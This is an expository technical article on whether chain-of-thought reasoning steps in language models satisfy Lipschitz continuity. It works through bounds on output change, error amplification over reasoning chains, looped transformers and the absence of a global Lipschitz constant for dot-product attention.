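# Lipschitz continuity as an assumption about neural network reasoning steps

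## What it means for a reasoning step to be Lipschitz continuous

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a fixed limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. Machine learning researchers use this property to describe how sensitive a neural network is to small changes in its input. Some analyses of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, assume that every step has this property. If every step does, a formula gives the most that a small change in the question can change the final state of the reasoning. Whether the steps of real language models satisfy the assumption depends first on how one defines a step and measures a change.

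A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

for every pair of inputs u and v. The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so ‖u − v‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant of f. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give the S-shaped function tanh as an example. Its slope is 1 − tanh²(x), which equals 1 at x = 0 and is smaller everywhere else, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Their counterexamples are the square root and the exponential. Between 0 and 0.0001 the square root climbs from 0 to 0.01, a hundred times the distance that the input has moved, and the ratio grows without limit closer to 0. The exponential has the same trouble at the other end of the line: its slope at x = 10 is already about 22,000. Both functions are continuous,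 but no single L covers all pairs of inputs.

### Norms, Jacobians and the composition rule

A neural network's states are vectors, often with thousands of entries, and a Lipschitz constant is incomplete without the norm, the rule used to measure their length. The 2-norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ∞-norm is the largest entry in absolute value, so the vector (3, 4) has length 5 under the 2-norm and 4 under the ∞-norm. For a function that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. This is the largest singular value of W under the 2-norm and the largest row sum of absolute entries under the ∞-norm. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) has a Lipschitz constant of about 1.41 under the 2-norm and 2 under the ∞-norm.

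A curved function stretches changes in its input by different amounts at different points. Its Jacobian at a point is the matrix of its partial derivatives there, and the operator norm of that matrix is the most the function can stretch a very small change at that point. Kim and colleagues use a textbook theorem which states that, for a differentiable Lipschitz function on the whole space, the Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the Jacobian's operator norm over all inputs. If that norm has no upper bound, the function has no Lipschitz constant.

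A neural network is a chain of simpler functions, and the Lipschitz constant of a chain is at most the product of its functions' constants. Suppose one function has constant 2 and the next has constant 3. The first turns a distance d into at most 2d, and the second turns 2d into at most 6d, so the chain's constant is at most 6. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove the general rule in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* and apply it layer by layer. For a plain feedforward network whose activation functions have constant 1, the Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the operator norms of the weight matrices.

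The product of the layers' operator norms is only an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and the true constant can be much smaller. For example, suppose a two-layer network acts on two numbers. The first layer multiplies the first number by 2 and the second by 0.5, then applies tanh to each. The second layer multiplies the first number by 0.5 and the second by 3. The operator norms are 2 and 3, so their product is 6. But the network stretches the first number by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the second by at most 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the true constant is 1.5. The product is four times too large because the two layers stretch different directions most. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) gives the same explanation for real networks, where the product is tight only where the derivatives of successive layers align. According to *Improved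 Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the bound is also loose because it allows activation functions any slope between −1 and 1, while ReLU, sigmoid and tanh never slope downwards.

Most modern networks also add a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + φ(x). For such a residual block, Luo and colleagues obtain an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of 1 plus the constant of φ. This bound is never below 1, even when the block shrinks distances. For example, if φ(x) = −0.5x, the bound is 1.5 but the true constant is 0.5.

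### Global constants, local constants and contractions

A global Lipschitz constant holds for every pair of inputs, while a local one holds only for pairs within a restricted set, such as a ball around one input. The exponential function has no global constant, but on the interval from 0 to 1 it has a local constant of about 2.72. A local constant can also be much smaller than the global one. For tanh, the global constant is 1, but the local constant on the interval from 2 to 3 is about 0.07. A local constant is useful only if the inputs stay inside the set it was computed for.

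A map from a space to itself with a Lipschitz constant below 1 is a contraction, and each application brings any two points closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction f on a complete space, such as Euclidean space, has exactly one fixed point, a point z∗ with f(z∗) = z∗, and repeated application converges to z∗ from any starting point. For example, f(z) = 0.5z + 1 has the fixed point 2. Starting from 10, repeated application gives 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and the distance to 2 halves each time.

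Contraction is sufficient for a process to settle, but not necessary. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) includes a small demonstration with a state of eight numbers. Each update keeps 0.368 of the old state and adds tanh(gain · Wh + e), where h is the state, e a fixed input and W a random matrix with an operator norm of about 5.39. The rules above give an upper bound of 0.368 + 5.39 × gain on the update's Lipschitz constant, which is below 1 only for gains under 0.117. In the simulation, the loop settled for gains up to 0.25 and kept moving from 0.30 on. It could settle at gains above 0.117 because the bound uses the global Lipschitz constant of tanh, which is 1, while the slope near the fixed point is smaller.

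### How a transformer produces a chain of thought

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table assigns each token a vector, called its embedding, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. The updated vectors are called hidden states. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes dot products between that token's "query" vector and the "key" vectors of the tokens it can draw on. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the "values". A small feedforward network then processes each position separately.

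The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the last hidden state at the final position. A selection rule picks one token, the software appends it to the text, and the model uses the longer text as input to generate the next token. A chain of thought is text generated this way, and the question normally stays at the start of the input throughout.

Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of softmax is 1/2, where earlier papers had given 1. Attention as a whole, however, has no global Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. It has only local constants on bounded sets of inputs.

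### The model h_k = f(h_{k−1}, x)

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, reduce this process to a single repeated function. A vector x represents the whole question and h_k is the state after step k. The chain starts from h_1 = f(0, x) and continues with h_k = f(h_{k−1}, x), so the question enters again at every step. The function f is the step map, and the Lipschitz assumption about it has two constants:

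‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)‖ ≤ γ ‖h − h′‖ + C ‖x − x′‖.

The state constant γ limits how much of a difference between two states remains, or how much it grows, after one step. The input constant C limits how much a difference between two questions adds in that step. For example, with single numbers in place of vectors, f(h, x) = 0.5 tanh(h) + 0.3x has γ = 0.5 and C = 0.3. If two runs have states 0.2 apart and questions 0.1 apart, their next states are at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13 apart. If the states were identical, the next states would still be 0.03 apart because the questions differ.

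For a fixed question x, γ < 1 makes the step a contraction in h, and the reasoning approaches a fixed point. That fixed point depends on x, so different questions generally lead to different fixed points, and contraction alone does not remove the effect of a change in wording. Combining the one-step bounds over K steps gives the bound on output change.

A transformer's input can be treated as a single vector x. Wang and colleagues show that one can pad a question to a maximum length and join its token embeddings into one long vector without losing anything. The state h is harder to fit to a transformer. Wang and colleagues start from a vector h that summarises all past reasoning tokens and a deterministic map that produces the next such vector. They also assume that this full map is Lipschitz, and f then inherits the property. Their argument therefore concerns notation and does not show that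 a transformer satisfies the assumption. When a transformer writes text, the next token depends through attention on hidden states at all earlier positions, and this collection grows with every token. One could let h stand for the whole collection, padded to a maximum size. But that is a much larger object than the last-layer vector that Wang and colleagues use as h in practice, and there is no reason to expect the same γ and C for both.

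### Layers, tokens, written lines and loops

The index k can count several different things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

A reasoning step can be one layer of the network. Distance is then measured by a norm on hidden states, and the composition rule for Lipschitz constants applies directly. But each layer has its own weights, so the step map changes from step to step, and a single γ must be at least as large as every layer's Lipschitz constant. In an ordinary network, the question's embeddings enter at the first layer and reach later layers only through the hidden states.

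If k counts generated tokens, then in one step the model runs through all its layers and selects a token. Before the selection, the output is a list of probabilities, and one can compare two such lists using, for example, half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding probabilities. After the selection, the output is a token from a finite list. Two tokens are either the same or different, and a small change in probabilities can switch one for another, which is a problem for any continuity assumption.

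A reasoning step usually means a written line of reasoning. Wang and colleagues count steps this way in their experiments, dividing the generated text with ROSCOE, a set of tools for scoring step-by-step reasoning, although their theory concerns vectors. Measuring the distance between two lines requires an encoder that turns sentences into vectors, and a different encoder will give different distances and a different constant. A line also contains many tokens. If each token step could enlarge a difference in the state by a factor of at most 1.1, the composition rule would allow a line of 30 tokens to enlarge it about 17 times. With a factor of 0.9, the same line would shrink it to about 4 per cent of its original size. So a value of γ for lines cannot be used for tokens, or the reverse.

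The closest match to h_k = f(h_{k−1}, x) is the looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly to its hidden states before it produces any text. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), each pass computes H(t) = Block(H(t−1) + H(0)), where H(0) holds the token embeddings of the input and plays the role of x. The model in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) instead joins an encoding of the input to the state on every pass, because without it the state can drift away from the input. Supplying the input again on each pass, called "input injection", is optional, and *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) lists the looped models Huginn and Parcae as having it and Ouro as lacking it. Its benefit is uncertain. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models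 via Looping* (2026) compared several forms of injection with a plain loop and found effects between −0.55 and +0.45 points, about the size of the spread between plain loops with different random seeds (0.65 points).

There is no agreed distance measure even for loops. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) tracks the relative change in each token's hidden state and treats a token as settled once the change stays under 2 per cent. In Huginn, tokens settle after different numbers of passes, so a single norm over the whole state hides much of the variation between them. *Looped Actor* (2026) adapts a model that originally stopped looping when its internal state stopped changing, so that it stops when its output probabilities are stable instead. These two criteria can disagree because the final readout may discard a large change in the state or magnify a small one.

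Claims that a loop contracts face a similar difficulty. *Solve the Loop* (2026) proves that, with a local constant L below 1 near the fixed point, the distance to that point after T passes is at most L^T times the starting distance. The paper notes that training does not guarantee this assumption, although the Jacobian's norm at the fixed point was generally below 1 in its experiments. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) penalizes a related quantity during training, the spectral radius of the Jacobian, which is the size of its largest eigenvalue. The spectral radius governs growth over many applications of the same matrix, but a single pass can still stretch a vector a lot, so a small spectral radius does not prove that γ is below 1 in the 2-norm. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius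 of 0.5 but sends the vector (0, 1) to (10, 0.5).

### Upper limits and typical changes

A Lipschitz constant describes the pairs of inputs whose difference the function magnifies most, and those pairs may be rare. For example, 100x and tanh(100x) both have the constant 100, so the constant alone cannot distinguish them. The function 100x multiplies every difference by 100, but tanh(100x) is nearly flat except in a narrow band around 0. Its slope is below 0.02 for 99.5 per cent of inputs between −10 and 10.

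In practice, the exact constant of a large network is usually infeasible to compute. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) therefore estimates lower and upper bounds, using local constants at sampled data points for the lower bound and the product of layer norms for the upper. The gap between them can be wide. For one network in *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), the product was 727.091, while the largest value over the tested images was 19.28. The true constant could lie anywhere between these figures, since the tested images need not include the worst case. The upper bound of 727 is correct for this network, but for many purposes it would be vacuous, meaning too high to rule anything out.

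Comparing the upper bounds of two functions also doesn't show which one's output changes more. The two-layer network above has a product bound of 6 but never enlarges a difference by more than a factor of 1.5. A function that doubles its input has an upper bound of only 2, yet it enlarges every difference by exactly that factor. Similarly, when a single model's upper bound falls as the number of reasoning steps grows, its actual output change can rise, fall or stay level.

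## The proved bound on output change after K steps

Suppose a model answers two versions of a question, x and x + δ, where the vector δ is the perturbation. Let ε_k be the difference between the two states after step k, so that ε_K is the output change of a chain with K steps. The Lipschitz assumption about the step map f is

‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)‖ ≤ γ ‖h − h′‖ + C ‖x − x′‖.

Just before step k, the two runs differ by ε_(k−1) in the state and by δ in the question, so the assumption gives

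‖ε_k‖ ≤ γ ‖ε_(k−1)‖ + C ‖δ‖.

Both runs start from the same zero state, so ε_0 = 0. Applying the inequality one step at a time gives

‖ε_1‖ ≤ C ‖δ‖

‖ε_2‖ ≤ γC ‖δ‖ + C ‖δ‖ = C(1 + γ) ‖δ‖

‖ε_3‖ ≤ γC(1 + γ) ‖δ‖ + C ‖δ‖ = C(1 + γ + γ²) ‖δ‖

and, after K steps,

‖ε_K‖ ≤ C(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(K−1)) ‖δ‖.

Each term in the sum corresponds to one reading of the question. The last step adds C‖δ‖, with no factor of γ. The difference introduced at the first step passes through K − 1 more steps, each of which multiplies it by at most γ.

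To add up the series, call it S. Multiplying S by γ removes the term 1 and adds the term γ^K, so S − γS = 1 − γ^K. For any γ other than 1, this gives

‖ε_K‖ ≤ C (1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ) · ‖δ‖.

If γ = 1, every term of the series is 1 and the bound is CK‖δ‖.

No smaller bound can hold for every step map with the same γ and C. When h and x are single numbers, the map f(h, x) = γh + Cx reaches the bound at every K, because each new contribution has the same sign as the earlier ones. Other maps with the same constants can stay far below it. For example, f(h, x) = −0.8h + x has γ = 0.8 and C = 1, but each step partly cancels the difference left by the previous one. Its output change is δ after one step, 0.2δ after two and 0.84δ after three, and it settles at about 0.56δ. The bound rises from ‖δ‖ towards 5‖δ‖.

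### Growth with the number of steps

The table gives the factor that multiplies ‖δ‖ when C = 1. For any other C, the factor is C times as large.

| Steps K | γ = 0.8 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 5 | 7.44 |
| 10 | 4.46 | 10 | about 26 |
| 50 | 5.00 | 50 | about 45,500 |
| Limit | 5 | none | none |

For γ below 1, the bound rises as K grows but never exceeds C‖δ‖/(1 − γ). The fixed points of the two questions also differ by at most this amount. If z and z′ are those fixed points, the assumption gives ‖z − z′‖ ≤ γ‖z − z′‖ + C‖δ‖, which rearranges to ‖z − z′‖ ≤ C‖δ‖/(1 − γ).

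The bound's limit and the number of steps it takes to approach it both depend heavily on how close γ is to 1. With C = 1 and γ = 0.8, the limit is 5, and the bound passes 90 per cent of it after 11 steps. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 100, and the bound passes 90 per cent of it after 230 steps.

If γ is even slightly above 1, the bound becomes very large over a long chain. With γ = 1.02 and C = 1, the factor is about 85 after 50 steps and about a million after 500. With γ = 0.98, it never exceeds 50. If a step is a single token, 500 steps is a fairly short chain of thought, so an estimate of γ would have to be accurate to within a few per cent to show whether the bound is useful.

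The bound is the same however finely one divides a computation into steps. Two consecutive steps with constants γ and C make one longer step with constants γ² and C(1 + γ). For γ = 0.8 and C = 1, these are 0.64 and 1.8. Ten short steps and five long ones both give a factor of 4.46. Comparing two values of K therefore makes sense only if both chains have the same γ and C.

Using the largest γ for every step can make the bound much too high. Suppose that odd steps enlarge a difference by a factor of 1.2, even steps shrink it by a factor of 0.6, and C = 1 at every step. Applying each step's own factor gives a bound of about 4.6 after ten steps, and the bound never exceeds 7.9 however many steps are added. The formula with γ = 1.2 gives about 26 after ten steps and keeps growing without limit. The output change can therefore stay bounded even when some steps enlarge differences.

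### How large a perturbation the bound allows

The state that produces an answer can change somewhat without changing the answer. Wang and colleagues point out that the answer to a multiple-choice question stays the same as long as the same option has the highest probability. They write R for the largest acceptable output change. For example, suppose the leading option is ahead by a score of 1, and a change in the state moves each score by at most twice the size of that change. Then R is 0.25, because a change of that size moves each score by at most 0.5 and cannot reverse the order. R therefore varies by question and is tiny when the top two options are nearly tied.

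Requiring the bound to stay at or below R and solving for the perturbation gives

‖δ‖ ≤ R(1 − γ) / (C(1 − γ^K)).

Any perturbation of this size or smaller is guaranteed to change the output by at most R. For R = 1, C = 1 and γ = 0.8, the tolerated perturbation is 1 for one step, 0.30 for five and 0.22 for ten. As K grows, it falls towards R(1 − γ)/C, which is 0.2 here. If γ = 1, the tolerated perturbation is R/(CK), which falls towards zero as K grows. If γ = 1.2, with the same R and C, it is about 0.04 after ten steps and 0.00002 after fifty.

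The result is an upper bound, so a perturbation larger than R(1 − γ)/C may or may not change the output by more than R. It therefore doesn't support the stronger claim by Wang and colleagues that, beyond this threshold, even an infinitely long chain cannot eliminate the output change. For example, take the step map f(h, x) = 0.8h + s(x), where s(x) equals x between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. Its constants are γ = 0.8 and C = 1, so the threshold for R = 1 is 0.2. The questions x = 2 and x = 7 are 5 apart, but s is 1 for both, so the two runs have identical states at every step.

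The paper's own example is a numerical problem that someone changes into a coding problem. The model will then not answer the original problem, however long it reasons, but that is because it has been given a different problem. Proving that some effect of a perturbation must remain would require a lower bound on the output change, which depends on more than γ and C.

### The claim that more steps lower the bound

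Wang and colleagues first released their analysis in September 2025, and the published version appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. Their Theorem 1 has an extra term:

‖ε_K‖ ≤ (A γ^K + C (1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)) ‖δ‖,

where A is the largest value of ‖ε_1‖/‖δ‖. They assume that γ is below 1, citing earlier work and values of γ that they fitted to experimental data. From the theorem they conclude that the bound falls as the number of steps grows, and so that longer reasoning can reduce the effect of a perturbation. The abstract puts the same claim in terms of the tolerated perturbation, which it describes as positively correlated with the number of steps.

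The first term of the bound does fall with K, because each step multiplies the difference in the state by γ. The second term rises, and Wang and colleagues themselves describe the perturbation in the question as accumulating from step to step. Whether the total rises or falls depends on A. Rearranging the factor in front of ‖δ‖ gives

C/(1 − γ) + (A − C/(1 − γ)) γ^K.

As K grows, γ^K shrinks towards zero and the expression approaches C/(1 − γ), from above if A is larger than that value and from below if A is smaller.

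The paper's definitions imply an upper limit on A, although this is a check made for this report, not a published correction. The first state is f(0, x) in one run and f(0, x + δ) in the other. Only the question differs, so ‖ε_1‖ ≤ C‖δ‖ and A is at most C. If γ is between 0 and 1 and C is positive, A is therefore smaller than C/(1 − γ), so the bound in Theorem 1 rises with every additional step and the tolerated perturbation falls. For A = C = 1 and γ = 0.8, the factor is 1.8 at one step, 3.69 at five and 4.57 at ten, with a limit of 5.

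The extra term comes from a substitution in the proof. The appendix correctly reaches

‖ε_K‖ ≤ γ^K ‖ε_0‖ + C ‖δ‖ (1 + γ + … + γ^(K−1)),

but the next line has ε_1 where ε_0 stood. Since ε_0 is zero, the first term should disappear. Putting ε_1 there doesn't make the theorem false, because adding a positive amount to a correct upper limit leaves it correct. In fact, if A = C, the theorem's bound for K steps is exactly the simpler bound for K + 1 steps. The numerical cost is small, but the added term is the only part of the bound that falls with K, and the claim about longer chains rests on it.

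The main text also contains a slip. It writes the accumulated part as a sum of Cγ^k from k = 1 to K, which equals γ times the formula beside it. The appendix starts the sum at k = 0 and gives the correct formula, so the slip does not affect the result.

Wang and colleagues use the claim to interpret their experiments. They found that outputs fluctuated less in chains with more steps, and they attribute the steadier answers of models trained for long reasoning partly to a larger K. The theorem cannot support this explanation, but it does not contradict the measurements either, because the output change can fall while the bound rises. This happens between the first and second steps for f(h, x) = −0.8h + x. Two models will also generally have different values of γ and C, so their chain lengths alone do not determine which has the lower bound.

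### When a longer chain does lower the bound

Additional steps lower the bound if the two runs start far enough apart. Suppose a separate and very sensitive map turns the question into a starting state, so that ‖ε_0‖ can be as large as 20‖δ‖, and ordinary steps with γ = 0.8 and C = 1 follow. The factor multiplying ‖δ‖ is then 5 + 15 × 0.8^K. It falls from 20 at the start to 17 after one step, 9.9 after five and 6.6 after ten, and again approaches 5. The first term of Theorem 1 would matter in this case, but Wang and colleagues exclude it by starting every run from zero. Their later theorem for linear attention ties A to the starting difference instead of ε_1, but that difference is also zero under the same definition.

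The fall continues all the way to zero if the difference sits only in an early state and never enters again. In the formula this means C = 0, which leaves

‖ε_K‖ ≤ γ^K ‖ε_0‖.

With γ = 0.8, at most 11 per cent of the original difference remains after ten steps and about 0.001 per cent after fifty. A looped transformer without input injection has this form. If its loop contracts, more passes reduce the effect of a change in wording.

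Such a loop also loses information about the question itself. When C = 0, all questions share a single fixed point, so the difference between 7 × 26 and 7 × 27 shrinks at the same guaranteed rate as the difference between two phrasings of 7 × 26. The model must either stop before it loses the information needed for the answer or use a step that does not contract in the directions that carry that information.

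In an intermediate case, a model might use the question for five steps, with γ = 0.8 and C = 1, and then stop using it, so that C = 0. The factor would rise to 3.36 and then fall to 1.10 over the next five steps. But in an ordinary chain of thought, the model can attend to the question at every token, so there is no reason to set C to zero.

Suppose instead that two runs have the same question, so δ = 0, but someone alters the state by ε_j after step j in one of them. The difference after step K is then at most γ^(K−j)‖ε_j‖. Ten further steps reduce the disturbance to at most 11 per cent of its original size if γ = 0.8, and can enlarge it about six times if γ = 1.2. For a contracting step map, a longer chain therefore gives better protection against a single early disturbance, but not against a change in the question, which the model reads again at every step.

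### When the disturbance is the model's own error

A model can also disturb its own reasoning by making a mistake. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies this case by keeping the question the same and comparing the model's chain with one in which every intermediate answer is right. The paper analyzes the error of the final answer, whereas ε_K only compares two runs of the model, both of which may be wrong.

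The paper describes a chain of thought as a series of smaller questions and answers. A "chain rule" determines each new question from the original prompt and all earlier questions and answers. Let M(q) be the model's answer to a question q, and G(q) the correct answer. In the paper's example, the prompt is 7 × 26, and the steps are 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42, and 140 + 42 = 182, which is the final answer. A prompt is called "recoverable" if correct answers to all the smaller questions lead to the correct final answer, as they do in this example.

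Suppose a model works out 7 × 26 in steps and answers every question one too high. It answers 15 to 7 × 2, so its next question is 10 × 15 instead of 10 × 14, and it answers 151. It answers 43 to 7 × 6. Its last question is then 151 + 43 instead of 140 + 42, and it answers 195. The correct answer is 182, so the final error is 13, although each answer was only 1 too high for the question the model was given. If it had answered 7 × 26 directly, it would have said 183.

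Zhang and colleagues split such an error into two parts. Let q_M be the last question in the model's own chain and q_G the last question in the correct chain. A loss ℓ measures how wrong an answer is. They require that ℓ be zero when the two answers are the same and that it obey the triangle inequality, so that a detour through a third answer never lowers the total. For a recoverable prompt x, the correct answer G(x) equals G(q_G), and the triangle inequality gives

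ℓ(M(q_M), G(x)) ≤ ℓ(M(q_M), M(q_G)) + ℓ(M(q_G), G(q_G)).

The average of the left side over test prompts is the reasoning risk. The average of the first term on the right is the trajectory-mismatch risk, the loss from reaching the wrong last question. The average of the second term is the oracle-trajectory risk, the loss on the last question when all earlier steps were correct. For the model that answers one too high, with absolute error as the loss, the first term is 195 − 183 = 12 and the second is 183 − 182 = 1.

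A chain of thought can reduce the oracle-trajectory risk. For example, a model trained only on single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition may be unable to answer 7 × 26 directly, but the chain rule turns this question into familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues treat this as domain adaptation, in which a model learns from one distribution of questions and must answer questions from another. Known results bound the oracle-trajectory risk by the sum of three quantities: the model's risk on its training distribution, a measure of how far the last questions are from that distribution, and a term that does not depend on the model.

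The two-part split holds only for recoverable prompts. Without them there is a third term, the loss from a chain rule that leads to the wrong answer even when every smaller answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues show that this term can be arbitrarily large even when the other two are zero. They also assume a fixed number of steps and a model that always gives the same answer to the same question. They expect that sampling tokens at random would complicate the notation without changing the basic conclusions, but they do not prove this.

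### The amplification factor

To bound the trajectory-mismatch risk, Zhang and colleagues assume that the model's answers, the chain rule and the loss are all stable. A function of several inputs is stable with constant s if it has a Lipschitz constant for each input and these constants add up to at most s. Let φ be the constant for the model's answers, ψ (δ in the paper) the constant for each step of the chain rule, and λ the constant for the loss. Let d be the largest distance between M(q) and G(q) over all possible questions q.

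The proof follows the distance Δ_k between the k-th questions of the two chains and the distance Γ_k between their k-th answers. The first question depends only on the prompt, so Δ_1 = 0. Two answers can differ because the questions differ or because the model makes a new error, which gives

Γ_k ≤ φ Δ_k + d.

The distance between the next questions is at most ψ times the largest distance between any earlier questions or answers. If each question depends only on the answer just before it, the two inequalities combine into

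Δ_k ≤ φψ Δ_(k−1) + ψd.

This is the same recursion as for a perturbed question, with φψ in place of γ and ψd in place of C‖δ‖. The perturbation enters again because the model can make a new error at every step. Unrolling the recursion gives Δ_K ≤ ψ d α_K, where

α_K = 1 + φψ + (φψ)² + … + (φψ)^(K−2).

Zhang and colleagues call α_K the amplification factor. It stays bounded if φψ is below 1, equals K − 1 if φψ is 1, and grows exponentially if φψ is above 1.

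This formula holds whenever φ is at least 1 or ψ is at most 1. If φ is below 1 and ψ above 1, the product φψ no longer settles the matter, because a new question can also depend directly on an earlier question. An error that travels by this route misses the answer step, which would have shrunk it, and grows by the full factor ψ each time. In the worst case, errors first build up through the answers for m + 1 steps and then grow through the questions alone. The amplification factor is the largest value, over all m from 0 to K − 2, of

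ψ^(K−2−m) × (1 + φψ + … + (φψ)^m).

In the last row of the following table, the worst chain grows exponentially even though φψ is only 0.6 and the simple series would never exceed 2.5. At K = 10, this chain has three steps through answers, followed by six through questions.

| φ | ψ | α at K = 5 | α at K = 10 | α at K = 50 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 2.95 | 4.33 | 5.00 | bounded |
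| 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 49 | linear |
| 1.2 | 1 | 5.37 | 20.8 | about 37,900 | exponential |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.35 | 5.85 | about 8,600 | exponential |

The full result is that the trajectory-mismatch risk is at most

(λφψ/2) × α_K × d.

The extra φ accounts for the model's answer to the last question. The factor λ/2 appears because the loss between identical answers is zero. Any loss between two different answers can therefore be produced by starting with identical answers and changing either one. This means the smaller of the loss's two constants is enough to bound it, and that constant is at most half their sum, or λ/2.

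For fixed φ and ψ, α_K never falls as K grows, so this bound on the risk a chain adds does not shrink with length either. Longer chains can still reduce the total risk if they end in a question that the model answers more reliably. So in this framework, any argument for longer reasoning must be based on the oracle-trajectory risk, which requires comparing the final questions with what the model learned in training.

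### The meaning of "tight"

Zhang and colleagues call their bound tight because, for every K of at least 2 and every choice of φ, ψ and λ, they can construct a case that reaches it exactly. The case uses ordinary numbers, a model with M(z) = φz, and a correct answer map that differs from M by exactly 1 on the first K − 1 questions of the correct chain. The two agree on the last question, so the oracle-trajectory risk is zero. The chain rule then passes each error on by the route that makes it largest. Therefore, no formula that uses only K, φ, ψ, λ, d and the oracle-trajectory risk could give a smaller upper bound that holds for all systems. The linear map f(h, x) = γh + Cx likewise reaches the bound on ε_K exactly.

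A bound that is tight in this sense can still be far above the error of a particular model. The model that answers one too high is an example. Suppose we measure distance by the numerical value of an expression, and count only how a step depends on earlier answers, since the prompt is the same in both chains. Then φ = 1, d = 1 and, for absolute error, λ = 2. The smallest valid ψ is 10, because one step multiplies by 10 and no other step needs a larger value. With K = 4, α is 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 and the bound on the trajectory-mismatch risk is 1,110. The actual value is 12. The bound is much larger because it allows for a tenfold increase at every step, and the real chain contains only one.

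The distance d, which adds to the gap, is the model's largest error over all possible questions, including ones that no chain would ever reach. A model that is almost always right but very wrong on one unusual input therefore has a large d and a large bound.

### What happens without stability

Zhang and colleagues also prove, with a separate construction for each, that all three stability assumptions are necessary. If any one fails, the trajectory-mismatch risk can equal the largest loss allowed for any chain of two or more steps. This can happen even when the oracle-trajectory risk is zero, the model is arbitrarily close to the correct answer on every question, and the other two constants are arbitrarily small.

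If the answer map is not stable, a single spike in it can turn a tiny early error into a large change in the output. For example, the model and the correct answer map might both give 0 everywhere except at one isolated question, where they give a large value. A tiny early error then moves the model's last question from 0 to the position of the spike. The model answers this question correctly, but it is the wrong question, so the output is large instead of 0. Improving the model's accuracy would not make the answer map stable, because the correct answer map has the same spike.

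An unstable chain rule can cause the same failure by branching. Suppose the rule selects one question if the first answer is exactly 0 and a very different one otherwise. A model that outputs a tiny positive number instead of 0 takes the wrong branch and stays on it in the later steps. Written reasoning contains many such branches, for example when a solution treats positive and negative values separately.

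In the third construction, the loss is 0 for an exactly correct answer and a fixed penalty for any other answer. The correct answer is always 0. The model multiplies each question by a small number, say 0.1, and the chain rule does the same to each answer, so both maps contract strongly. A five-step chain starting from 1 ends at 0.000000001, which is very close to the correct answer but still receives the full penalty.

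Exact-match scoring, which is common for mathematics problems, is a loss of this kind. Setting the distance between any two different texts to 1 makes it stable, but it also makes the bound vacuous. With a penalty of 1, λ is 2. Unless the model gives the same answer to everything, φ is 1, and d is 1 if the model is wrong on even one possible question. A chain rule that uses any of its input has ψ of at least 1. The bound is therefore at least α_K, which is never below 1, and the loss itself cannot exceed 1.

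## What is proved about transformer attention

The bound on output change after K steps needs finite constants γ and C, and it stays small over a long chain only if γ is below 1. Attention makes both requirements hard to meet, because its weights depend on the same tokens it averages.

### Dot-product attention on unbounded inputs

Kim and colleagues prove that standard dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant under any p-norm, including the 2-norm and the ∞-norm. They assume only that none of the layer's weight matrices is zero.

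Let the tokens be x_1, …, x_n, and let a be the product of the query and key weights. Token i gives token j the score a·x_i·x_j. Softmax turns these scores into weights P_ij, and the output at position i is

f_i = P_i1 x_1 + P_i2 x_2 + … + P_in x_n.

A small change in x_i affects f_i in three ways. It changes one of the numbers in the average, which contributes P_ii to the derivative. It changes the query, which shifts all the weights and contributes a times the variance of the tokens under those weights. It also changes token i's own key, which contributes a·x_i·P_ii·(x_i − f_i).

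At x_i = 0, every score in the row is zero, so each token gets the weight 1/n. The key term disappears, and the derivative is

∂f_i/∂x_i = a × (variance of the tokens) + 1/n.

The other tokens can be arbitrarily far apart, so the variance is unbounded. This derivative is one entry of the Jacobian, so if it can grow without limit, the Jacobian's operator norm can too, and no Lipschitz constant exists.

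For the three inputs (0, s, −s) with a = 1, the variance is 2s²/3, so the derivative of the first output is (1 + 2s²)/3. This is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Small finite changes can also have large effects. With s = 100, moving the first input from 0 to 0.01 moves the first output from 0 to about 57.5.

The output stays between −100 and 100 because it is an average of numbers in that range. The attention switches from an even split to almost complete concentration on the token 100 within a very small interval. When the first number is 1, its weight on the token 100 is already practically 1 and the derivative is practically 0.

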